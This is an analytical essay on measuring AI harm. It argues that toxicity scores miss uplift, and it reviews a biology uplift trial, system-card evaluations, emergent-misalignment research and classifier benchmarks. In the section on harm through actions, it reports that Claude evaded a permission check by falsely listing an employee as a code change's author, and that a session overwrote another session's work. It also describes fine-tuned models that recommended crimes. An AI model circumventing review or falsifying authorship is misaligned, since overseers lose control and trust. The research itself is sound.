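Uplift can come from volume alone. Suppose one tailored scam email in a thousand leads to a payment, whether a person or a chatbot writes it. A swindler who has time to write 100 by hand has about a 10% chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.999^100). If a chatbot lets him send 10,000, his chance is above 99.9%. The uplift is zero for getting a particular person to pay and about 90 percentage points for getting at least one person to pay, so researchers who report an uplift have to say which task they mean.

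### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on biology is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which they describe as the largest of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

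The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries on search pages. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before the assignment. The participants then worked largely on their own, without a protocol or instructions on which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had submitted them.

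The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with chatbots completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The measured uplift was 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points.

The numbers are far too small to conclude from this that the chatbots made things slightly worse. If two more people in the chatbot group had finished, the measured uplift would have been positive. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate of 6.6% is taken as exact, the completion rate with a chatbot could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 17%, which puts the true uplift anywhere from −5 to +11 percentage points.

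The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers or forecasters expected. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish, an uplift of about 22 percentage points. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, an uplift of 15 points. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

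The results for individual tasks were a little more informative. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This uplift of 13.5 percentage points fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the uplift was 17.2 points and met the standard. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and the chatbots may have affected who stayed. The chatbot group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

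Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, there is an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. The uplift in percentage points depends on how many people would succeed without a chatbot. At a ratio of 1.42, it is about 4 points if 10% would succeed and 21 points if 50% would.

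The researchers also divided the four tasks after the basic pipetting exercise into 22 steps, and a larger share of the chatbot group reached 21 of them. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may eventually finish, but the trial ended too early to find out.

Hong and colleagues had chosen the chatbots for their strong results on biology tests, some of which compare models with experts, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why the chatbots failed. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also easier to learn from a demonstration. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

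Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without chatbots became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while people with chatbots became less convinced that theirs had. This is a reason for caution about measuring uplift by asking people how much a model could help.

The trial does not establish how much uplift a determined attacker would get. Its participants were paid volunteers who could not study the subject outside their sessions, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image to the chatbots. More skilled users might have gained more, although participants who used the chatbots heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used them lightly. But the participants were also given a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project.

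The age of the models also limits the findings. The trial started with chatbots available in June 2025, and participants gained access to two newer ones before it ended in August. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices using mid-2025 chatbots, and policymakers could only guess whether it holds for the models of late 2026.

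### Uplift in system cards

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from their developers. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and both depend on who receives the help. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

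Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold and judges that the model has not reached CB-2, though it calls the second judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It still believes that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

Two of the tests behind these judgements are uplift trials in which participants write plans but don't carry them out. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with the internet alone. Outside specialists graded their plans. The chemists with the model did significantly better, and the uplift was mostly moderate on Anthropic's scale. The comparison group makes this a test of uplift, but it had only three people, so one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result. The grades also measure the quality of a plan, not the probability of carrying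 it out.

In the biology trial, five teams of three used the model to construct attack scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work. Assessors stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one. Anthropic mentions no internet-only teams for comparison, so the reported uplift is the participants' own estimate of how much the model helped.

Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model might replace rare experts came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Graders estimated the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without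 AI tools.

This exercise doesn't measure uplift in the strict sense, because all six teams had the model and graders only estimated the time saved. But it suggests that Mythos 5 can narrow the gap between a generalist and a world-leading specialist, at least in planning. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. That matters because, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, good advice did not reliably lead to finished laboratory work.

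Anthropic reports the models' conduct in conversation in a separate part of the card, which covers how they respond to requests that would break the company's usage policy, to users in distress and to politically sensitive questions. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like their predecessors in these areas, even though the weapons results led Anthropic to add new safeguards. The conduct tests cover much more than rudeness, but they did not detect the change in uplift because they were not designed to measure it.

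Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, makes a similar division. The company again treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and finds only a modest difference in this respect from Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model. The results for conduct were more mixed. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of its answers about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

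The improvement in conversations about biological weapons did not change the model's CB-1 status. Anthropic bases that status on what the model could enable someone to do, so training the model to refuse more often would not be enough to remove the status. The refusals and the extra biological safeguards that Anthropic applies to Opus 5.5 may still prevent harm, because uplift for a member of the public depends on both what the model knows and how much of that knowledge the person can get from it.

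### Harm through actions

Many models can now take actions as well as write answers. A coding agent, for example, can edit files and run commands on its user's computer, so it can do damage without writing anything a reader would find offensive.

Anthropic documents an attempt of this kind in its June 2026 card. An employee asked Claude to help add changes to the company's shared code. Because an AI agent had written the changes, they needed approval from two people, rather than the one required for changes written by a person. Claude tried to record the employee as the author, following a note it had saved for itself earlier, but a permission check blocked the attempt. This was one of nine cases in a sample of 886 in which Claude worked around a block instead of stopping.

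The text consisted of a few commands and brief progress notes. A toxicity classifier would not flag it, because the problem was a false name in an author field. Nobody had asked Claude to do harm, and the permission check prevented any harm. In another session, however, Claude overwrote a change that a parallel Claude session had saved to the same code.

A malicious user can ask for harmful actions outright. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which often involves the same commands.

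Developers have begun to check actions as well as words. Anthropic has added a classifier that examines a coding agent's actions before the computer executes them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The company also tests its models in thousands of simulated scenarios and observes what they do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits users set.

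## Why incivility and uplift are separate constructs

A construct is the defined property that researchers want a measurement to capture. Incivility and uplift are separate constructs. A chatbot can insult its user without giving anyone dangerous help, and an AI agent can do harm, such as overwriting a colleague's work, without producing a rude word. Jigsaw built its toxicity score to capture something close to incivility, but people sometimes cite a low score as evidence that a model is safe in every respect, including uplift.

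The argument against doing so has four steps:

1. Incivility is a relation between an expression and the people who read it.
2. Uplift is a relation between information or action and what a person can then accomplish.
3. Either can change while the other stays the same.
4. So a measure of incivility is not, without further evidence, a measure of uplift.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is only the claim that incivility and uplift can vary separately. They may still rise and fall together much of the time, and step 4 is compatible with evidence that they do.

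### What incivility and uplift depend on

The same words can be rude in one setting and unremarkable in another. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They should all be killed", which sounds violent until the reader learns that the previous sentence was about buggy experiments. It also points out that members of a group may accept a reclaimed slur from one another but not from an outsider. A language model can't belong to the group, so it is unclear how readers would take the word from a chatbot.

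The argument requires only that rudeness depends on how people take an expression, not on what they could do with it, so it doesn't matter that some insults are probably rude whoever hears them.

Uplift depends on what a person can do with the text, so the same politely worded procedure for making a poison helps a chemistry student more than it helps a professional chemist.

How dangerous a response is depends partly on what the model can do. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but people may judge it less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. Both models could respond equally politely to someone trying to build a weapon, but only GPT-5's response would be likely to help.

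### Four texts and their rewrites

To test step 3, suppose someone takes four imaginary chatbot answers and rewrites each in the opposite tone without changing its content.

| Answer | Toxicity score | Uplift | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude and harmless: a bread recipe that calls the reader an idiot | high | none | score falls, still no uplift |
| Polite and harmless: friendly advice on mending a bicycle tyre | low | none | score rises, still no uplift |
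| Rude and dangerous: working malware, with remarks that mock the user | high | some | score falls, same uplift |
| Polite and dangerous: a correct poison procedure in the tone of a manual | low | some | score rises, same uplift |

The scores are estimates based on how toxicity classifiers work, not measurements. Uplift refers to how much the answer helps someone who has the skill to use it but lacked the information.

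In each case, the toxicity score changes without any change in uplift. For example, adding a friendly swear word to "You are great" raised its Perspective score from 0.03 to 0.82.

It is just as easy to change the uplift without changing the tone. If the chatbot gets one quantity in the poison procedure badly wrong, the procedure may stop working, but the answer will be no ruder.

For some kinds of harm, however, the text works partly through its tone, so changing the tone changes both incivility and uplift. A fraud like Grok's charity email relies on courtesy, so making it ruder reduces the uplift. A harasser who asks for a message to frighten a former partner wants hostility, so a polite rewrite would probably reduce both the toxicity score and the uplift.

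These cases are compatible with step 3, which requires only that tone be a poor guide to usefulness in some texts. But they do show that the relationship between the two has no fixed direction. Depending on the task, rudeness may help someone who wants to do harm, hinder them or make no difference.

### Harm, offence and separate lists of risks

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, drew a similar distinction in the 1980s, when he treated harm and offence in separate books. For him, harm sets back a person's interests, while offence produces a disagreeable state of mind, such as disgust or embarrassment. A burglar can harm a family who are away and know nothing about it, and a crude joke can offend them without setting back their interests.

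Feinberg's distinction between offense and harm doesn't exactly match the one between incivility and uplift. Sustained abuse can harm people as well as offend them by driving them out of public life, which is the problem Perspective's designers set out to solve. Uplift increases somebody's ability to cause harm but isn't itself harm. The distinction is still useful because a person's reaction to something is a poor guide to how much damage it does.

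Researchers who list the risks of language models have generally put incivility and uplift in separate categories. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks in six areas. It puts toxic language in the first area, with discrimination and exclusion, and puts scams, fraud and computer code for viruses or weapon systems in the fourth, malicious uses. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which compares many such lists, started from a later version of this list, which still puts hate speech and malicious uses in different areas.

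Weidinger and colleagues also trace the two areas to different causes. Toxic language comes largely from harmful language in the training text, while malicious use comes from people who set out to cause harm with the model. Different causes can call for different remedies. Removing abusive passages from the training text may make a model more polite, but it doesn't stop a swindler from using the model to write a charming email.

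The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 profile of generative AI risks also lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately from obscene, degrading or abusive content. However, another of its headings groups dangerous, violent and hateful content together.

Rauh and colleagues classify harms by who suffers them. A text can harm the people it describes, the person who reads it or the person who appears to have written it. It can also harm society at large without referring to anyone, as in their example of a language model used for weapons research. When they sorted 17 existing tests of language models this way, they assigned none to the society category.

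Rauh and colleagues examined Perspective as a case study. Its definition of toxicity concerns readers who may leave a discussion, whereas many of the tests built on it concern harm to the people a text describes. The comments it was trained on also differ in length, topic and style from much of what language models write. Rauh and colleagues class this as an instance of the "portability trap", other researchers' term for the mistake of moving an algorithm from the social setting it was designed for into a different one. The fit is already doubtful for insults to people in the text, and it is worse for weapons research, where the text may not insult anyone.

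### A broader definition of toxicity

Researchers are free to define "toxicity" to include every kind of harmful output, but a new definition doesn't change the classifier. Rauh and colleagues note that people who use Perspective cannot modify its definition of toxicity. If a researcher defines toxicity to include help with weapons and then reports a Perspective score, the score still predicts how many people would find the text rude, not whether the text provides that help.

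A developer could instead build a new classifier for the broad definition, trained on examples of rudeness, fraud, weapons and so on. That would be reasonable, but a single total from it would be hard to interpret. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, a model gives 50 rude ones and 5 that provide uplift, and that after further training it gives 5 rude ones and 10 that provide uplift. The total falls from 55 to 15, even though the number of answers that could help someone hurt people doubles.

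Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend measuring the parts of a composite property separately. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that almost half of the definitions given for what a benchmark measured were open to dispute. "Harmlessness" is one of their examples. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, for using a single success rate for very different kinds of harm.

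### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long dealt with this sort of problem because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from tests. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same construct. It has discriminant validity if its results don't merely track a different construct.

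Campbell and Fiske (1959) recommended measuring at least two properties by at least two methods, because two tests can agree for the wrong reason. For example, Perspective and Detoxify probably give similar scores to many texts, but both learned from labels that Jigsaw collected, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either measures incivility well. Agreement between Perspective and a new panel of readers would be better evidence.

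In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computer systems. They warn that checking a measure against others that have not been properly validated can create a false sense of security. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

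Discriminant validity requires that measurements of two constructs correlate only as far as the constructs themselves are related. If incivility and uplift are loosely related, good measures of them should correlate loosely. A toxicity classifier that gives low scores to polite instructions for making poison therefore passes a test of discriminant validity, and the mistake is to read those scores as a measure of danger.

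Jacobs and Wallach also describe a plausible proxy that failed. Some American health-care providers use software meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, so that they can be enrolled in programmes that offer extra care. Need is hard to measure, so many of these systems predict each patient's future costs instead. Sicker people tend to cost more, but Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Other researchers found that only 18% of the patients one such system selected were Black, even though Black Americans have worse health on average.

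Even very accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the software, because its error was treating cost as a measure of need. Similarly, a toxicity classifier can predict readers' reactions almost perfectly and still fail to measure uplift, because rudeness is a doubtful measure of danger. Inferring danger from rudeness is less justified than inferring need from cost, since sick people usually do cost more to treat, while there is no general reason for dangerous instructions to be rude.

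### Evidence for toxicity as a proxy

To justify using toxicity as a proxy for uplift, which is harder to measure, a researcher would first need to compare it with a separate measure of uplift. Uplift is difficult to measure for single answers, and even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured it only for chatbots as a whole. As a rougher substitute, experts could grade how far each answer would advance a particular person's project.

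The researcher would then have to show that answers with higher toxicity scores tend to give more uplift. The comparison should include answers to requests for help with fraud, malware and weapons, because the proxy has to work for those requests. It should also use several models, because one model may use abusive language when it discusses crime while another does not.

A correlation across existing answers wouldn't show what happens when a developer changes the tone. The researcher could test this by having people rewrite some of the dangerous answers politely, as in the grid above, and then grading them again. If the toxicity scores fall and the grades don't, a developer can improve the score without making the model safer.

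Finally, a proxy for uplift would need a scale that relates changes in the score to changes in uplift. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The score has roughly halved, but there is no reason to think users' exposure to harm has halved, because researchers have not established how the scale relates to events in the world. For the same reason, they could not infer from the score how much uplift had changed, even if both moved in the same direction.

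Benchmark developers often skip this kind of work. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar properties.

### Correlation in real traffic

A more practical objection is that toxicity and uplift may well be correlated in everyday chatbot conversations. People who want to hurt others may write angrily, and some models may reply in the same tone. A toxicity filter would then catch some dangerous assistance, however the two constructs are defined.

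Incivility and uplift are plausibly correlated, but the correlation may be small. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label a large collection of questions and answers for 14 kinds of harm. The category for hate speech and offensive language had a correlation of 0.408 with discrimination, a closely related category. Offensive language has less in common with, say, help with financial crime, so that correlation is probably weaker.

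People wrote the collection's questions to provoke unsafe answers, so the correlations in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower. The labels also record whether an answer falls under a category of harm, not whether it gives anyone uplift.

A hypothetical example shows how much a given correlation between toxicity and uplift would matter. Suppose both are normally distributed across a chatbot's answers, with correlation *r*, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The operator now deletes the most toxic 5% of answers.

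The deleted answers have an average toxicity of 2.06. Toxicity averages zero over all the answers, so the remaining 95% must have an average of

−(0.05 × 2.06) / 0.95 = −0.109.

For two variables of this kind, an answer with toxicity *x* has an expected uplift of *r* × *x*. Deleting the toxic answers therefore lowers the average uplift by *r* × 0.109 standard deviations.

| Correlation (*r*) | Fall in average uplift (standard deviations) | Share of the most useful 1% of answers deleted |
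|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.109 | 100% |

Average uplift falls very little at a correlation of 0.1, and the fall is still small at 0.5. But the average understates the filter's benefit, because most serious harm probably comes from a few answers that give a lot of uplift. The last column shows the share of the top 1% of answers by uplift that the filter would delete. At a correlation of 0.5, it would delete about 36% of them, seven times as many as random deletion would. That would be a real benefit, but almost two thirds of the most dangerous answers would remain. At 0.1, about 92% would remain.

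Most answers provide no uplift and a few may provide a lot, so real uplift doesn't follow a bell curve. A real filter could do better or worse than these figures.

The example also depends on what the operator does with the toxic answers. If a second model rewrites them politely but keeps their content, the average uplift from technical answers doesn't fall, even if the original correlation was perfect. Rewriting rude answers politely can lower the average toxicity score as much as deleting them, but only deleting them takes information away from the person who asked.

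How often people make each kind of request matters too. Yu and colleagues combined a benchmark's refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content, which made up 0.14% of the traffic, and 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 0.79%. Multiplying the share it did not refuse by the frequency gives about 7 answers per 100,000 requests for hate and about 150 for violence. (The paper prints a figure for violence more than seven times as high, which does not follow from its own formula.)

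If the model had refused every request for hateful content, the total for the two categories would have fallen from about 160 per 100,000 to about 153. Many of the remaining answers about violence may have given no uplift, and the benchmark's requests may differ from those of real users. But the estimate illustrates how a developer could eliminate one kind of bad answer without reducing another kind that makes up most of the total.

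### A "toxic persona" inside the model

The last objection is that the same internal process might make a model both rude and dangerous. If so, rudeness may be a symptom of danger, and the distinction between the two constructs may matter less than it seems to.

An experiment at OpenAI gives this idea some support. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o, after further training on code with deliberate security flaws, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) set out to explain it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

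Researchers generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained copies of the model on each set, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. Another model graded the replies for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

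To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of separate patterns, or latents. They proceeded in four stages:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million latents before and after the bad training, and picked out 1,000 candidates whose activity had increased.
2. They artificially strengthened each candidate in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model began to misbehave.
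3. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, and checked that weakening them in the badly trained copies reduced the misbehaviour.
4. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

The most powerful of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model answer like a comically evil character.

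They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, during its first stage of training, and that training on bad advice then makes the villain more active, because a villain would give bad advice. The model then picks up the villain's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four models that outside researchers can inspect. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these latents, they repeatedly found stories about villainous characters and domination.

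Incivility and harmful advice are separate properties, even though they can have a common cause. In stories, the person who insults everybody is often the one planning the crime, so a model that learns from stories may learn the two together. Height and weight are related in a similar way. Both increase as children grow, so they are closely correlated across a school, but you can't tell that an adult has lost ten kilos by measuring their height.

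The OpenAI results suggest that misbehaviour involves several distinct properties. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas strengthening a latent linked to sarcasm and satire did produce falsehoods. The ten latents were related but not equivalent. If misbehaviour were a single quantity, strengthening any of them should have had similar effects.

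The word "toxic" can also mislead here, because it is the researchers' name for a pattern inside the model and has no direct connection with a toxicity score. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the same pattern the "misaligned persona". Its example texts include an airman laughing about having fired on a crowd and a schemer who expects to trap a man into marriage. These texts are unpleasant, but the speakers are not rude to the people they are talking to.

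The experiment also did not measure uplift. The advice to rob a bank, for example, contains no insult and encourages crime without making anyone better at it. The study would count it as misaligned and many policies would prohibit it, but both its toxicity and its uplift could be close to zero.

A model may give dangerous assistance without being malicious. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no training to refuse harmful ones. This version is presumably much more likely than the standard one to explain how to make a poison. Yet it gave misaligned answers to only 7% of the test questions, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general malice.

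The latent may still be useful as a warning sign. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though graders had found no misaligned answers at that level. A developer who monitored it might notice a problem that neither the toxicity scores nor the answers had revealed. But the latent would signal that the model had begun to imitate a villain, so it might miss a model that explains a poison in its ordinary role as a patient and courteous assistant.

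## What toxicity classifiers catch when tested on dangerous material

In 2023 and 2024, several teams of researchers tested Perspective on questions and answers about weapons, drugs, fraud and other crimes. Most of them were promoting their own tools, so their tests tend to favour Perspective's rivals, but the results for each kind of danger are still informative. Perspective caught some of the hateful, sexual and self-harm material, but hardly any of the material about weapons or drugs.

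### Meta's comparison with Llama Guard

The most detailed figures come from Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a guard model of the same name. This small language model reads a written policy and a conversation, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability it gives to "unsafe".

To train and test Llama Guard, the researchers took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. One of Meta's models answered them, sometimes cooperating and sometimes refusing. Meta's red team, which looks for harmful behaviour in models, then labelled each message and each answer as safe or as belonging to one of six unsafe categories. The researchers trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs and tested it on the rest.

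Perspective has no score for weapons or drugs, so the researchers used the highest of its attribute scores, and a text counted as flagged if any attribute scored high enough. This rule favors Perspective, because a weapons answer that happens to contain a swear word can count as caught. The researchers also gave Perspective an easier task within each category. For example, it had to separate weapons texts only from safe ones, while Llama Guard also had to separate them from every other kind of unsafe text.

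Llama Guard had a larger advantage, however. The red team that labeled the test set had also labeled Llama Guard's training data under the same policy, whereas Perspective was trained on labels about rude comments.

### Reading the AUPRC figures

Inan and colleagues compared the tools by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually reduces precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so the area under it measures how well the classifier ranks unsafe texts above safe ones without depending on a single threshold.

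Suppose a classifier ranks 100 answers from highest score to lowest, and three of them are about weapons. A standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average of the precision at each weapons answer, where precision is the share of answers up to that point that are about weapons. If the three answers rank first, precision is 1 at each, so the AUPRC is 1. If they rank 20th, 40th and 60th, precision is 1/20, 2/40 and 3/60, which all equal 0.05, so the AUPRC is 0.05.

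Perspective scored 0.048 on weapons responses in Meta's dataset, while Llama Guard scored 0.716. A moderator working down Perspective's ranked list would find roughly one weapons response in every 21 she read. The dataset has 222 weapons responses and 6,550 safe ones, so she would find about one in 30 if she read the two groups together in random order. Perspective's ranking was therefore little better than random.

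The share of unsafe items differs between categories, so each AUPRC needs its own baseline, which is the score a random ranking would get. The table gives the results for responses. The baselines come from the category proportions in the whole dataset, which should be close to those in the test quarter because the researchers split the data at random.

| Category of response | Random ranking | Perspective | Llama Guard |
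|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe responses | 0.53 | 0.699 | 0.953 |
| Violence and hate | 0.23 | 0.558 | 0.835 |
| Sexual content | 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.787 |
| Criminal planning | 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.933 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.03 | 0.048 | 0.716 |
| Controlled substances | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.922 |
| Self-harm | 0.01 | 0.093 | 0.943 |

Perspective's scores can't be compared directly across categories, because a random ranking would score higher in some than in others. Its score for criminal planning is 0.501, about ten times its 0.048 for weapons, but a random ranking would get 0.40 for criminal planning. Its scores for controlled substances and self-harm are almost the same, although the first is close to chance and the second is about six times what a random ranking would get.

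Perspective did clearly better than chance on violence and hate. Meta's policy puts slurs and hateful statements in the same category as help in planning violence, so much of this success may come from detecting incivility. The overall figure of 0.699 doesn't show these differences between categories. Criminal planning and violence make up most of the unsafe responses and weapons only 3%, so a classifier could miss every weapons answer with little effect on its overall score.

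OpenAI's moderation tool, which has categories for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, did about as badly as Perspective on the same two subjects. It scored 0.060 on weapons responses and 0.067 on controlled substances, and the second score was slightly below the random baseline.

### Recall at a threshold of 0.5

In an appendix, Inan and colleagues report precision and recall for five tools at a threshold of 0.5. Perspective's recall on users' messages about weapons was 0.114.

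The recall figures for all five tools correspond to whole numbers out of 35 (Perspective's 0.114 is 4/35), which suggests that the test quarter contained 35 weapons prompts, though the paper does not state the number. With that count, the precision figures give the approximate number of false alarms.

| Tool | Weapons prompts caught, out of 35 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 2 | about 60 |
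| Perspective | 4 | about 80 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 23 | about 230 |
| Llama Guard | 33 | about 20 |
| GPT-4 | 34 | about 620 |

Thirty-five prompts are a very small sample, so if Perspective caught 4 of them, its true recall on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 27%. The result for drugs is firmer, because a recall of 0.008 is consistent with catching one prompt out of 133.

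Recall needs to be read together with precision, because any tool can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. GPT-4 caught nearly every weapons prompt, but it also flagged about a third of the roughly 1,800 safe ones.

Perspective did no better on answers than on prompts. Its recall of 0.067 is consistent with flagging 3 of 45 weapons answers, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 140 safe answers. If the quarter of the data used for testing held a quarter of the safe answers, Perspective flagged 8% or 9% of those it was tested on. At this threshold, then, it was no more likely to flag an answer about weapons than a safe one.

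The labels record whether content is prohibited, not whether it would help someone cause harm. Meta's policy on weapons covers statements that encourage or condone a crime as well as instructions for committing it. Meta also counts a reply to someone who says they want to hurt themselves as a violation if it lacks links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. Some of the weapons answers that Perspective missed may therefore have been useless to an attacker. But nothing suggests that Perspective would do better on the useful ones, which are probably more drily worded.

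### Explicit words and long answers

Meta's figures do not show what Perspective reacted to. Ji and colleagues examined this in an appendix to their BeaverTails paper. They asked four language models 140 provocative questions, ten for each of their 14 kinds of harm. Two of the models were versions of Alpaca, which often gave harmful answers, and the others were Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which rarely did. The researchers submitted each question and answer to Perspective as one text and compared its scores with labels from human annotators, GPT-4 and their own classifier.

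The annotators, the researchers' classifier and GPT-4 all judged Alpaca's answers harmful in several categories where Perspective's scores were consistently low, including terrorism and organised crime, drugs and weapons, and animal abuse. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single judgement would be, but the classifier was trained on labels from the same team of annotators, so GPT-4 is the main outside check.

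Perspective made the opposite error with sexually explicit questions. It flagged texts in this category even though people, GPT-4 and the researchers' classifier rated nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers as harmless. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Perspective's sensitivity to particular words. Because they submitted the question along with the answer, an explicit word in the question could raise the score of a tactful refusal. A chatbot that declines a crude request may therefore get a higher toxicity score than one that calmly answers a question about explosives.

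They also found that Perspective's scores depended strongly on length. Extra text without harmful keywords lowered the score, so a crude sentence would tend to score lower inside a long, polite answer than on its own. This is a separate problem from the 501-character limit, which makes Perspective ignore later text.

The appendix describes these patterns in words, and the individual scores are in a supplementary worksheet. Each category has only ten questions, so the patterns are more useful for explaining Perspective's errors than for estimating how common those errors are.

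### The 72% accuracy figure

One published result looks much more favourable. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) report in *SimpleSafetyTests* that Perspective correctly classified 72% of chatbot responses in a test on subjects including physical harm and fraud.

The researchers wrote 100 short prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, with 20 in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. They gave the prompts to 15 language models, once with an added instruction to be careful and once without, and collected 3,000 responses. Three trained annotators labelled every response, and all three agreed on 92% of them. They judged 608 responses unsafe and 2,392 safe.

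The researchers used Perspective's highest attribute score and a threshold of 0.5, much as Meta did. Perspective classified 86% of the safe responses correctly, but only 18% of the unsafe ones.

| Response | Flagged by Perspective | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (608) | 109 | 499 |
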